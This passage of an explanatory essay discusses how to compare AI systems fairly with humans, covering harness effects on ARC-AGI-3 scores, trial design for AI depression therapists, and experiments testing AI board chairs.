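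That benchmark's latest successor is a set of small video games without instructions, whose controls, rules and goal the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% therefore reflects how the games were selected and doesn't show how well any one person would do.

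The foundation scores an AI on each level against only the players who finished it. It divides their median number of moves by the AI's and squares the result, so an AI that needs 100 moves where the median finisher needed 10 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A perfect score therefore represents a hypothetical player who finishes every level and matches the median finisher's number of moves on each. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

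For the social tests, the designer should compare the AI with whole people or whole teams, working as they normally do. In therapy, that means one therapist who treats one patient from start to finish. If the designer instead picks the best moments from 20 therapists' sessions, the AI is compared with a therapist who doesn't exist.

### What counts as the machine

A comparison needs to describe the machine as carefully as the people. A language model relies on other software to play a game or chair a meeting. This software, which developers call a harness, shows the model the situation, carries out its decisions, stores its notes and controls how much of the past it can see.

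ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, and the run cost less, with a harness that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

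OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure. Many news reports compared it with the 7.8% scored by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. TNW, which admitted making the same mistake in its own coverage, explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The improvement is still enormous on that comparison.

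In July, OpenAI investigated Sol's low scores and found two problems with the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

If a board chair forgot her reasons for each remark as soon as she had made it, and had only her own notes to go on, nobody would say that a rival with an ordinary memory was getting extra help. The human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so in this respect the 99.9% run matches their conditions more closely. There is a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness, because it gives every company's model the same interface and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. ARC Prize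 now publishes both scores. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI on the basis of either, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended.

A third harness went well beyond helping with memory and let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, Astra built separate tools to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The human testers had no scratch pad and could not run code, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

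People can also build their own knowledge of a test into a harness. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few of the public games. It raised the score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another game. The higher score presumably reflects some of the researchers' intelligence as well as the model's.

A human board chair may have notes, a secretary and a lawyer. The notes extend her memory, and the secretary finds the papers and reminds her what the board agreed in March, much as a good harness would for an AI. The lawyer supplies expertise she lacks, but if he also tells her how to handle a director who is threatening to resign, he is doing part of the job being tested. A harness with a script for handling that director would be doing the same.

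Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because customers will use the whole system and its parts may be impossible to separate. They admit this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, so they recommend giving the human participants the same tools the AI is expected to use. In a test based on a board meeting, both sides should have what a chair normally has. If the AI can search the minutes of every past meeting in a second, the human should have a secretary who knows where to look. If one side can consult a lawyer, the other should be able to consult the same lawyer, and the test report should include what the lawyer told them.

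The budget also needs a limit. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, averaged over the 55 games in the set, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Marcus and Brundage suggest allowing about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, a generous allowance for a task such as writing an obituary.

They also rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task. The same rule would suit the three social tests. A briefing on the company and its directors is fair, because a new human chair would get one.

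## Testing whether an AI can cure depression

"Curing depression" could mean ending the illness everywhere, as vaccination ended smallpox, or helping one person get well. No human has ended the illness, so an AI that did would be superhuman, and one that didn't could still be human-level. Therapists do help individual patients recover, though by no means all of them, so a human-level test should use the second meaning.

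Even for one person, "cure" is too strong a word, because roughly half of the people who recover from a first episode of depression eventually have another. Researchers instead use four narrower terms, defined by scores on a symptom scale. Most trials of AI therapists use the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine questions about symptoms over the past two weeks, such as changes in sleep or appetite and thoughts of being better off dead. The patient rates each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 10 or more out of 27 suggests major depression.

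- Response is a fall of at least half in the score.
- Remission is a score too low to count as depression, usually below 5 on the PHQ-9.
- Recovery is remission that lasts, usually for several months or more.
- Relapse is a return of depression after remission.

Suppose a woman starts treatment with a depression score of 16. At week 8 she scores 8, so she has responded but is not in remission. At week 12 she scores 4 and is in remission. Ten months later she scores 15 and is almost as ill as when she began. An evaluator who stopped at week 8 or week 12 would miss this and record a success.

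The cut-offs can also mislead. A patient whose score falls from 11 to 9 has dropped below the cut-off for major depression but may feel no different, while one whose score falls from 26 to 13 is much better but still above it. A designer should choose the main measure before the trial starts, or the company could pick whichever one its AI did best on.

### How often therapists succeed

In the 1950s the psychologist Hans Eysenck suggested that psychotherapy might not work at all. Researchers have since run hundreds of trials. *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change* (Pim Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021) pooled 228 of them. About two months after the start, 41% of therapy patients had responded, compared with 17% of people receiving usual care and 16% of those on a waiting list. About a third of therapy patients reached remission, compared with 7%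 to 13% of the others.

Under a looser definition, therapy looks more successful, but its advantage over control groups looks smaller. An earlier analysis by the same group, *The effects of psychotherapies for major depression in adults* (2014), pooled 92 studies and found that 62% of therapy patients no longer met the criteria for major depression afterwards, compared with 43% of people in control groups.

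Remission is the better main measure because it is closest to what a patient means by being well. Two in three patients do not reach remission with therapy, so a designer who expects an AI to cure most of its patients expects more than human therapists can do.

When Cuijpers and colleagues corrected for poor trial methods, unpublished failures and waiting-list comparisons, the average effect size of human therapy fell from about 0.7 to about 0.3. It would therefore be unfair to compare an AI's result in a rigorous trial with the uncorrected figure for humans, or its result in a weak trial with the corrected one. It is safest to test AI and human therapists in the same trial.

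Therapists also differ in how well their patients do, and researchers usually attribute around 5% of the variation in outcomes to the therapist. The standard deviation between therapists is therefore √0.05, or about 0.22, of the standard deviation in patients' outcomes. If an average therapist gets 33% of patients into remission and outcomes follow a bell curve, a therapist one standard deviation better than average gets about 41%, and one a standard deviation worse gets about 25%. A trial with only two or three therapists could easily compare the AI with unusually good or bad ones. The type of therapy matters less, since the established types get similar results.

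### Beating a waiting list

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI therapist to go through a randomised trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. They sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on the app during the first four weeks.

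Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but the trial included no therapists for comparison. After eight weeks, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot's depressed users and by 4.2 points among depressed people on the waiting list, who therefore improved more than half as much without the chatbot.

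The remaining 3.7 points are a large benefit. But to say that they match a therapist's results, Jacobson has to compare them with other trials, which may have differed in how ill their patients were and how much their control groups improved. Heinz and colleagues recommend a future trial against in-person therapy of similar length.

A waiting list is an unreliable standard because people on it do very differently from one trial to the next, so the same chatbot could look excellent against one waiting list and useless against another. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by four points, while those in an Israeli trial of another chatbot got worse by one point. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI therapies for social anxiety, people on the waiting list improved by about half a standard deviation. The people using the AIs improved more, but the trial was too small to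 distinguish the difference from chance at the end of treatment.

Pooled results are much weaker than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, by the physician Yusuf Yesil (2026), summarises a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that combined 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The average effect on depression was *g* = −0.21 (negative means fewer symptoms), or about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 6 points. The 95% confidence interval was −0.41 to −0.02. A stricter method that allows for uncertainty about how much the trials really differ widened the interval to −0.46 to 0.04, so the true average could be zero.

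Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. The trials also disagreed with each other more than chance would explain, which is unsurprising because they tested different chatbots on different people. The average shows that generative AI as a class has no proven large effect on depression, but it is a poor guide to what the best system could do.

### What the conversation adds

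Some of the benefit may come from things that have little to do with the AI's skill, such as setting aside time to think about one's problems or expecting to feel better. Barbora Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ChatMind, a chatbot built for therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment among 147 adults over three weeks. Both chatbots beat no treatment on the PHQ-9, with effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44, and the difference between them was a trivial 0.03.

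This doesn't show that ChatGPT is as good as a specialised therapy chatbot. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4, so either chatbot could be better than the other by nearly as much as both were better than no treatment. On a second depression scale, which also covers how much depression disrupts daily life, neither chatbot was clearly better than no treatment.

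Mirai So (2026) used a cleaner design in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, a study of 1,187 adults in Japan. Two groups followed the same online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that keep them depressed. One group also got automatic replies that offered empathy and advice on the exercises, while the other got neutral replies such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that the course used "the latest technology", so their expectations should have been similar. The empathy and advice kept more people doing their weekly exercises, but PHQ-9 scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The software was a narrow system trained on 28,718 records from earlier users of the course. A modern chatbot might do better, and the same design would be a good way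 to test one.

About one in eight pregnant women and new mothers have depressive symptoms, according to *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026). *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports another disappointing result, from a trial in which giving such women access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce depression or anxiety over a full year. Offering people a chatbot is a weaker treatment than having them use it, since some will never open it. But a health service can only offer it, and a year is a more realistic test than three weeks.

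### Sessions that look good

The comparison with human therapists that most favors AI comes from Limbic, a British company that sells AI for mental health care. In its study, published in *Nature Medicine*, 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text session of CBT. Some talked to one of six licensed therapists, some to a language model, and some to the same model with Limbic's "cognitive layer", which checks the patient's messages for emotional states and safety concerns and revises the model's replies before the patient sees them. Clinicians who didn't know whether a therapist or an AI had conducted each session then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how well a therapist conducts CBT.

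Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* reports that the layer raised the model's score by 43%, and that 74.3% of the sessions that used it scored higher than the top tenth of the human sessions. Patients reported about as strong a bond with the AI as with the therapists.

These scores are ratings of quality on a scale designed for people. The scale includes points for setting an agenda and asking for feedback, which a language model can do every time. Among human therapists, ratings of competence have predicted patients' recovery only weakly. If that is also true of AI, a system could score higher than every therapist and still cure fewer patients.

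Limbic also found that patients whose sessions used the layer more were more likely to have recovered ten weeks later. But patients weren't randomly assigned to use it more or less. Those who write more, or whose problems suit CBT, may both trigger the layer more often and recover more often. The study is good evidence that an AI can conduct a text session that clinicians admire, although six therapists are too few to represent the profession.

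### Trials against human therapists

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Israel that comes closer to what is needed. The researchers randomly assigned 977 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list. Kai's users talked to it through WhatsApp or iMessage for 12 weeks. The therapy groups met for 90 minutes a week over the same period, each with about 20 students and a licensed clinical psychologist.

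| | Average PHQ-9 at the start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Group therapy | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Waiting list | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

At 12 weeks, the estimated difference between Kai and group therapy was 0.65 points in Kai's favour. This was not significant under the strict threshold the researchers used because they were testing several outcomes. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues analysed data from 995 students in what appears to be the same trial and found that Kai beat the waiting list by two points. ConsultantLive titled its interview about that paper *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*.

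For depression, the statistics support the word "matches" better than one might expect. Three months after treatment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between Kai and group therapy ran from 1.9 points in Kai's favour to 0.2 points in group therapy's favour. If the data are sound, Kai is unlikely to have been more than 0.2 points worse.

The human therapy in the trial was a weak comparison, however. If 20 students share 90 minutes equally, each gets four and a half minutes, while Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week in a conversation about themselves. Group therapy barely changed the students' depression scores, so matching it was not hard. Only about a third of the students scored 10 or more at the start, and the trial excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, taking psychiatric medication or already in therapy.

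Among the students who started at 10 or more, 46% of Kai's users were below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 26% in group therapy and 14% on the waiting list. Three months later the figures were 51%, 38% and 37%, and the differences were no longer significant. By then more than a third of all the students had stopped answering the questionnaires. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, so an independent team should repeat the trial, preferably comparing Kai with individual therapy.

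An older chatbot, Woebot, has a more explicit claim to have equalled human therapists. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial that found four weeks of Woebot non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group for depression, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. But the trial reported no significance testing, so it provides little support for the claim.

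### Showing that the AI is no worse

Suppose 40 patients see an AI and 40 see therapists. Eight of the AI's patients reach remission (20%) and 14 of the therapists' do (35%). The 15-point difference is not statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval runs from the AI being 34 points worse to 4 points better. A careless company could announce that its AI was "not significantly different from human therapists" when the best estimate is that therapists bring nearly twice as many patients to remission. A smaller trial is more likely to find no significant difference, even if therapists really are better.

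A non-inferiority trial prevents this by making the company rule out a serious shortfall. The designer first sets a margin, such as 10 percentage points of remission. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in remission rates lies above −10 points. A small trial has a wide interval and will usually fail, so the company has a reason to run a large one.

The number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

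*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the remission rate expected in both arms and *m* is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an AI that is really 10 points worse to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an AI that is really as good as the therapists an 80% chance of passing. With remission at 33% and a margin of 10 points,

*n* = 7.84 × 2 × 0.33 × 0.67 / 0.01 ≈ 347

so the trial needs about 694 patients altogether. The table shows how some invented results would come out.

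| Patients per arm | Remission with AI | Remission with therapists | Difference in points (95% interval) | Verdict with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 35% | −15 (−34 to +4) | Not shown to be non-inferior |
| 347 | 31% | 33% | −2 (−9 to +5) | Non-inferior |
| 347 | 29% | 33% | −4 (−11 to +3) | Not shown to be non-inferior |
| 2,000 | 29% | 33% | −4 (−7 to −1) | Non-inferior, but significantly worse |

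In the last row, the AI is almost certainly worse than the therapists, but almost certainly by less than 10 points, so the result is not a contradiction. A health service with a two-year queue might gladly accept this AI, but a company could not use the result to claim that its AI performs at least as well as a therapist.

Ten points is also a generous margin. If remission is about 10% without treatment and 33% with therapy, therapy adds 23 points, and an AI could lose more than 40% of that benefit and still be within the margin. A 5-point margin would be more convincing, but it would require four times as many patients, nearly 1,400 per arm.

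Patients who share a therapist tend to have similar results, which complicates the calculation. If each therapist treats 20 patients and the 5% figure applies to remission, the human arm's 347 patients provide only as much information as 178 unrelated ones. With five patients per therapist, they are equivalent to about 289, but the trial then needs 70 therapists. The AI arm avoids this problem because the trial is testing a claim about one AI, which treats every patient in that arm.

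Sloppiness hurts the company in most trials because it makes a real effect harder to find, but it can help in a non-inferiority trial, where anything that blurs the difference between the arms makes the AI look closer to the therapists. Skipped sessions and badly trained therapists both have this effect. Enrolling mildly depressed patients can have it too. Response to therapy tends to rise with the severity of the depression, while improvement without therapy stays about the same, so good and useless treatments are hardest to tell apart in mild cases. The trial should therefore enrol patients with moderate and severe depression, and it should include a small third group on a waiting list to confirm that the therapists were helping.

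Patients will know whether they are talking to a machine unless researchers mislead them, as a trial in Stockholm did. Researchers should therefore use a blinded assessor as well as the questionnaire to judge remission.

Researchers already run trials like this to compare human therapists. SUMMIT, which Kaliush (2025) describes, was a non-inferiority trial for pregnant women and new mothers with depressive symptoms in Chicago, Chapel Hill and Toronto. It compared specialist with non-specialist clinicians, and in-person with video delivery, for a therapy of six to eight weekly sessions. A trial with the same design could include an AI as another arm.

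Recruiting patients may be the hardest part of such a test. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, researchers offered a chatbot called Wysa to patients waiting for therapy at a London health service. They screened 2,161 patients to get 76 into the trial and then lost touch with 30 of them. Those who remained improved by about 2.6 points with or without Wysa. At the same recruitment rate, a trial with 694 patients would have to screen almost 20,000.

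### Crises, dropouts and relapse

During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Kai's makers had licensed clinicians review conversations its software flagged as high-risk. These precautions were right, but as a result both trials tested a chatbot backed up by clinicians. Michael Heinz, Therabot's lead researcher, said in Dartmouth's announcement that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

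In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz describes a more modest role, in which the chatbot helps a patient with an assignment after a therapy session. Researchers would test this by comparing therapy plus chatbot with therapy alone, and a good result would not show that the chatbot could do the therapist's job.

In a test of whether an AI can replace a therapist, both arms should have the same emergency team, and the evaluators should record every time the team steps in and why. If it steps in far more often for the AI than for the therapists, the AI has not matched them, even if remission rates are equal. Excluding suicidal patients makes a trial safer but removes one of the hardest parts of a therapist's job. Such a trial can show only that the AI is as good as a therapist for patients who are not suicidal.

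Even a large trial will miss rare disasters. If none of the AI's 347 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 347, or nearly 1%. At that rate, more than 8,000 of a million users would be seriously harmed. Evaluators would therefore have to keep monitoring the AI after it passed.

Some patients also get worse in ordinary therapy, so the test needs a definition of deterioration that applies to both arms. The definition can greatly change the result. Cuijpers and colleagues had estimated how many young people get worse during therapy for depression. In *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, McAleavey (2022) argued that they had misinterpreted the reliable change index, a common measure meant to separate real changes from measurement error. *Efficacy and moderators of psychological interventions in treating subclinical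 symptoms of depression*, a plan for a large pooled analysis, specifies both that index and a 50% rise in symptoms as measures of deterioration before the analysis begins. A trial of an AI therapist should also specify both in advance.

Counting dropouts can change which treatment looks better. Suppose 100 patients start with an AI, 60 finish and 24 of those reach remission. Another 100 start with therapists, 80 finish and 30 of those reach remission. Among people who finished, the AI has the higher remission rate, 40% to 37.5%. But if nobody who dropped out got better, the therapists have the higher rate among everyone who started, 30% to 24%. The second comparison is fairer, because keeping a discouraged patient in treatment is part of a therapist's work. Dropout can be high with chatbots. In Kuta's trial, only 39% of the people assigned to the therapy chatbot completed all nine sessions,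 compared with 62% of those assigned to ChatGPT. Researchers should try to interview everyone at the end of a trial, including those who left after a week.

Hardly any of the 20 trials in the 2026 meta-analysis followed patients for more than three months, so they provide little evidence about relapse. A designer should follow both arms for at least a year after treatment and decide beforehand whether patients may keep the AI. Patients could go on using a chatbot long after a course of therapy would usually have ended. A patient who stays well only as long as she talks to it every night resembles someone who stays well on antidepressants, whom doctors would count as in remission, but she may also be dependent on the chatbot. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students spent about twice as long with the chatbot each week as the least lonely. The evaluators should report relapse separately for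 people who still use the AI and people who have stopped, and ask both groups how much they see their friends.

Because the trial follows patients for a year, the company will probably have replaced the model before the results arrive. Researchers finished treating patients in the Therabot, ChatMind and Kai trials before the end of 2025, so those trials do not show what the models of late 2026 can do. The company should keep the tested version unchanged throughout the trial. To make the same claim for a successor, it should run at least a shorter trial of the new model against the old one, because a model that is better at mathematics may be worse at detecting that a patient has stopped answering.

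## Testing whether an AI can run a board meeting

A depression trial can give every patient the same questionnaire, but no standard questionnaire measures how well a board meeting went. A chair also does much of the work before or after the meeting. A test designer therefore has to start by listing the things a chair does that others could observe.

An invented furniture maker has two factories and a board of seven, including the chair. The older factory is losing money, and the board has two hours to decide whether to close it.

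| Part of the job | What the chair has to do | What an observer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Put the factory first and leave enough time for it | Minutes planned and minutes spent on each item |
| Papers | Make sure directors have the costs of closing as well as the savings, and have read both | When the papers went out, and how many directors can answer simple questions about them |
| Who speaks | Draw out the quiet director who used to run the factory | Each director's share of the speaking time |
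| Conflict | Keep two directors who dislike each other arguing about the factory | Interruptions, and whether each can state the other's case afterwards |
| Decision | Say what the board has agreed, check that it has, and get it into the minutes | Whether directors, asked separately, describe the same decision |
| Follow-through | Find out whether the managers have started | Which actions the company finished by the deadline |

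One easy test is to ask the directors separately what they decided. If five of them think they decided to close the factory and two think they asked for another report, the chair has failed, even if the meeting was pleasant.

Drawing up the agenda is more than clerical work, because a chair who leaves a decision about a factory off it delays that decision for another month. *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’* (Shein, 2025) describes a warning to this effect from researchers writing for *Harvard Business Review*. A test of whether an AI can do the chair's job should therefore require the AI to write the agenda itself.

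Software can already collect some of these records in a real boardroom. *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, relays the technology consultant Brandon Hutcheson's account of a family-owned European company almost 200 years old. For six months, an AI only listened and read material that included the directors' private notes. On contested items, one director in three had written down doubts without voicing them.

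The AI then attended every meeting. It measured how long each director spoke, how often directors challenged one another and how quickly they agreed, and afterwards it showed the board the pattern without naming anyone. Within four meetings, the two most talkative directors' share of the speaking time fell from nearly two-thirds to well under half, and the gap between directors' private notes and spoken opinions almost disappeared. The board also took about twice as long to agree on contested items, which would have counted as a failure in a test that rewarded short meetings.

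Hutcheson had no second company for comparison, and directors may behave better whenever they know they are being timed, whether by an AI or by a person with a stopwatch. The AI also never chaired a meeting, so the case is more useful for its measurements than as evidence that an AI can run one.

### Conduct, decisions and results

One way to score a board chair is to have experienced chairs watch the meeting and rate how she ran it. They can do this the same day, and they judge only what she controlled, so a market collapse a month later doesn't affect her rating. But raters may reward whatever sounds like good chairing, just as clinicians can admire a therapy session that does the patient little good.

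Another way is to judge the board's decision. Real decisions don't come with a known right answer, but a designer can write a case that does. Suppose all seven directors of the furniture maker know the same four reasons to close the old factory. Each director except the chair also knows one reason to keep it that nobody else has heard. Each of those six knows four reasons to close the factory and one to keep it, but together they know four reasons to close it and six to keep it. If all the reasons carry equal weight, keeping it is the right answer.

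Evaluators can test an AI chair with what group psychologists call a hidden profile, here a case in which six reasons for the right decision are each known to only one director. A chair who calls a quick vote will get a unanimous wrong decision, but one who asks each director what the others might not know will probably get the right one. Evaluators can check the final vote and count how many of the six reasons came out, and they can write as many new cases as they need.

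A hidden profile tests whether a chair can get people to pool what they know, but it assumes they want the same thing. Hutcheson's company had accumulated €600 million in reserves. The AI treated the money as something to optimise, while the family valued it because it let them refuse a takeover or outside investors. Neither was wrong about the facts. In such a case, a test designer can only ask whether the decision serves the aims the owners would endorse after hearing the arguments.

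The last way is to wait and see how the company does, which is what the shareholders care about. Unfortunately, a chair is one small influence among many. Imagine that a good chair adds 1 percentage point to a company's annual return on its assets, and that returns differ between companies with a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need this many companies in each group:

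*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 10² / 1² ≈ 1,568

More than 3,000 companies would have to let a computer choose their chair at random. Studying one company's history is easier, but it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. Hutcheson said that over a decade his client's decisions to defer a project or run a pilot first had been right only two times in ten, at an estimated cost of €380 million. That figure depends on what the company would have earned from projects it never started.

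A sensible compromise is to measure results soon after the meeting. After ninety days, an evaluator can check whether the managers have carried out the decision, whether the directors still support it and whether anyone has had to reopen it. A chair could score perfectly on all three measures by steering the board towards a trivial decision, so the test's designer should choose in advance which question the board must decide. Ratings of conduct are then most useful for working out why a chair failed.

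### Six human boards and one made of software

The best-known comparison so far comes from the French business school INSEAD and the Mack Institute for Innovation Management at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes how the researchers set up six boards of human executives and one of AI chatbots. All seven got the same agenda and business case for a two-hour meeting. The human boards assessed themselves afterwards, and independent experts and AI assessors rated all seven under eight headings:

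- decision quality
- how practical the decision was to implement
- collective learning
- director participation
- use of facts
- fair and inclusive process
- depth of exploration
- chair performance

The AI board did better on almost everything. Both sets of assessors said the humans "hesitated and circled around options", while the AI board reached clear decisions with contingencies and next steps. The humans showed "limited engagement with the pre-read", while the AI board cited figures from the papers and reconciled discrepancies during the meeting. The assessors found the AI board weak in the "informal, interpersonal and cultural aspects of governance".

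INSEAD's own summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, reports that the AI board was significantly better on decision quality, evidence, inclusivity and planning for implementation. Neither account gives the scores, so the size of the AI board's lead is unclear. The accounts also don't state whether the assessors knew which board was which.

Even assessors who had not been told which transcripts came from AI could probably have guessed, because everybody in those meetings had read the board papers. An editor could rewrite all the transcripts as minutes in the same style, but that would hide much of the evidence about how the chair handled the meeting. AI assessors may also favour text that resembles their own, though their agreement with the human experts is somewhat reassuring.

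The small number of boards is a bigger weakness. If the AI board's performance came from the same distribution as that of the six human boards, it would still come first one time in seven by chance. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty. Winning on most of the eight criteria adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same assessors applied all eight to the same meeting, and an assessor who admires a board's decision will probably admire its use of facts too.

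The researchers could reduce the chance of a fluke by running the AI board again. If AI and human boards were equally good, two AI boards would both beat all six human boards by luck one time in 28, because two boards can fall among eight places in 28 equally likely ways. With three AI boards, the chance would be one in 84. Repeating the same case would still show only that the system is good at that case.

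The human boards may also have been easier to beat than real boards. If the executives came together only for the exercise, they had less reason to read the board papers than directors who have to live with the decision and might be sued over it.

The AI chair in this experiment managed only AI directors, so repeating the experiment any number of times would not show that an AI can chair people. The software processed the papers instantly, followed standard board protocol and used a structured memory system. The chair of such a board doesn't have to deal with directors who arrive late or resent last month's vote. The experiment filled two of the four boxes below.

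| | Human directors | AI directors |
|---|---|---|
| Human chair | The six human boards | Not tested |
| AI chair | Not tested | The AI board |

The difference between the two tested combinations could be due to the chair, the directors or both. A human chair might also look very good if all her directors had memorised the board papers. To find out whether an AI can do the chair's job, researchers have to keep the directors human and change only the chair.

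Testers also have to watch each chair work with several groups. *Leadership Skills*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that measuring leadership has meant observing people with multiple randomly assigned teams, which is expensive. It reports a cheaper method in which human managers lead AI agents, and their results strongly predict how well they lead people. Boards of AI agents therefore look promising for screening human chairs. But an AI chair might do much better with agents built like itself than with people, so testers would have to check whether the prediction also holds for AI chairs.

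For the main test, a designer could recruit 20 boards and have each meet twice, once under the AI and once under a professional chair, with a different case each time and the order chosen at random. Each board is then its own comparison, which removes some of the differences between boards. The margin of error, in standard deviations, is roughly

2 × √(2(1 − *r*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of boards and *r* is the correlation between a board's scores in its two meetings. With 20 boards and a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 0.45, half what it would be if ten of the boards had the AI and the other ten had human chairs.

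When the same directors meet twice, those who learn to share their private information under a good chair may go on doing so under a bad one. Random order stops this habit from favouring either chair, but the habit still makes the two look more alike, which would help a weak AI pass a non-inferiority test. Leaving a few weeks between meetings would help, and comparing only the first meetings would show how serious the problem was.

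The two lead researchers make modest claims for AI boards. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD told Stern that AI could summarise papers, work out alternative scenarios or tell the chair that one director had spoken for too long and another not at all. Valery Yakubovich of Wharton said he could not see when anyone would be sure that AI would act without major mistakes.

### Why a simple decision can be hard to make

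An earlier experiment tested AI as a chief executive. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that 344 people took part between February and July 2024 in a game that simulated the car industry, with data on past prices, sales and economic trends. AI models did better than the human participants on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable shocks. One of the researchers, Hamza Mudassir, owned the company that designed the game.

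The 2024 models are out of date, so their trouble with shocks doesn't show how current models would perform. The game's setting is still a limitation. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, objected that all the studies it knew of took place in artificial conditions, while real executives face changing problems that nobody has defined for them, often with inaccurate data. The player in the game could also set a price without persuading a sales director to accept it.

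The game left out what Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder than the Task*, call organisational task difficulty, which comes from having to get information and authority from other people. They distinguish it from technical task difficulty, which remains even when someone has all the information and authority a task requires. In one of their examples, a human resources employee must work out colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the information is scattered between a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these sources conflict.

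Closing a factory is similar. An accountant could compare the costs and savings in an afternoon if everyone supplied honest figures. Barres and colleagues identify six features of organisations that make such work harder, and all six could come up in the furniture maker's two-hour meeting. The last column shows how many of 522 prominent benchmarks claim to include each feature.

| Feature | In the board meeting | Benchmarks |
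|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | The closure plan depends on the budget, and the budget depends on the closure plan | 19 |
| Information structure | Only the operations director knows that the newer factory's main saw is failing | 66 |
| Authority structure | The board can vote to close, but the bank must agree to the cost, and nobody will cross the retired founder | 27 |
| Temporal structure | The old factory's lease renews on Friday | 34 |
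| Incentive structure | The finance director's bonus depends on this year's savings | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | Halfway through the meeting, the largest customer cancels an order | 45 |

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) are described as covering any of the six features, and 60 of those cover just one. Only 81 report how well systems cope with at least one feature separately from the overall score. On the others, the score doesn't show whether a model failed because it misunderstood the task or because it asked the wrong colleague.

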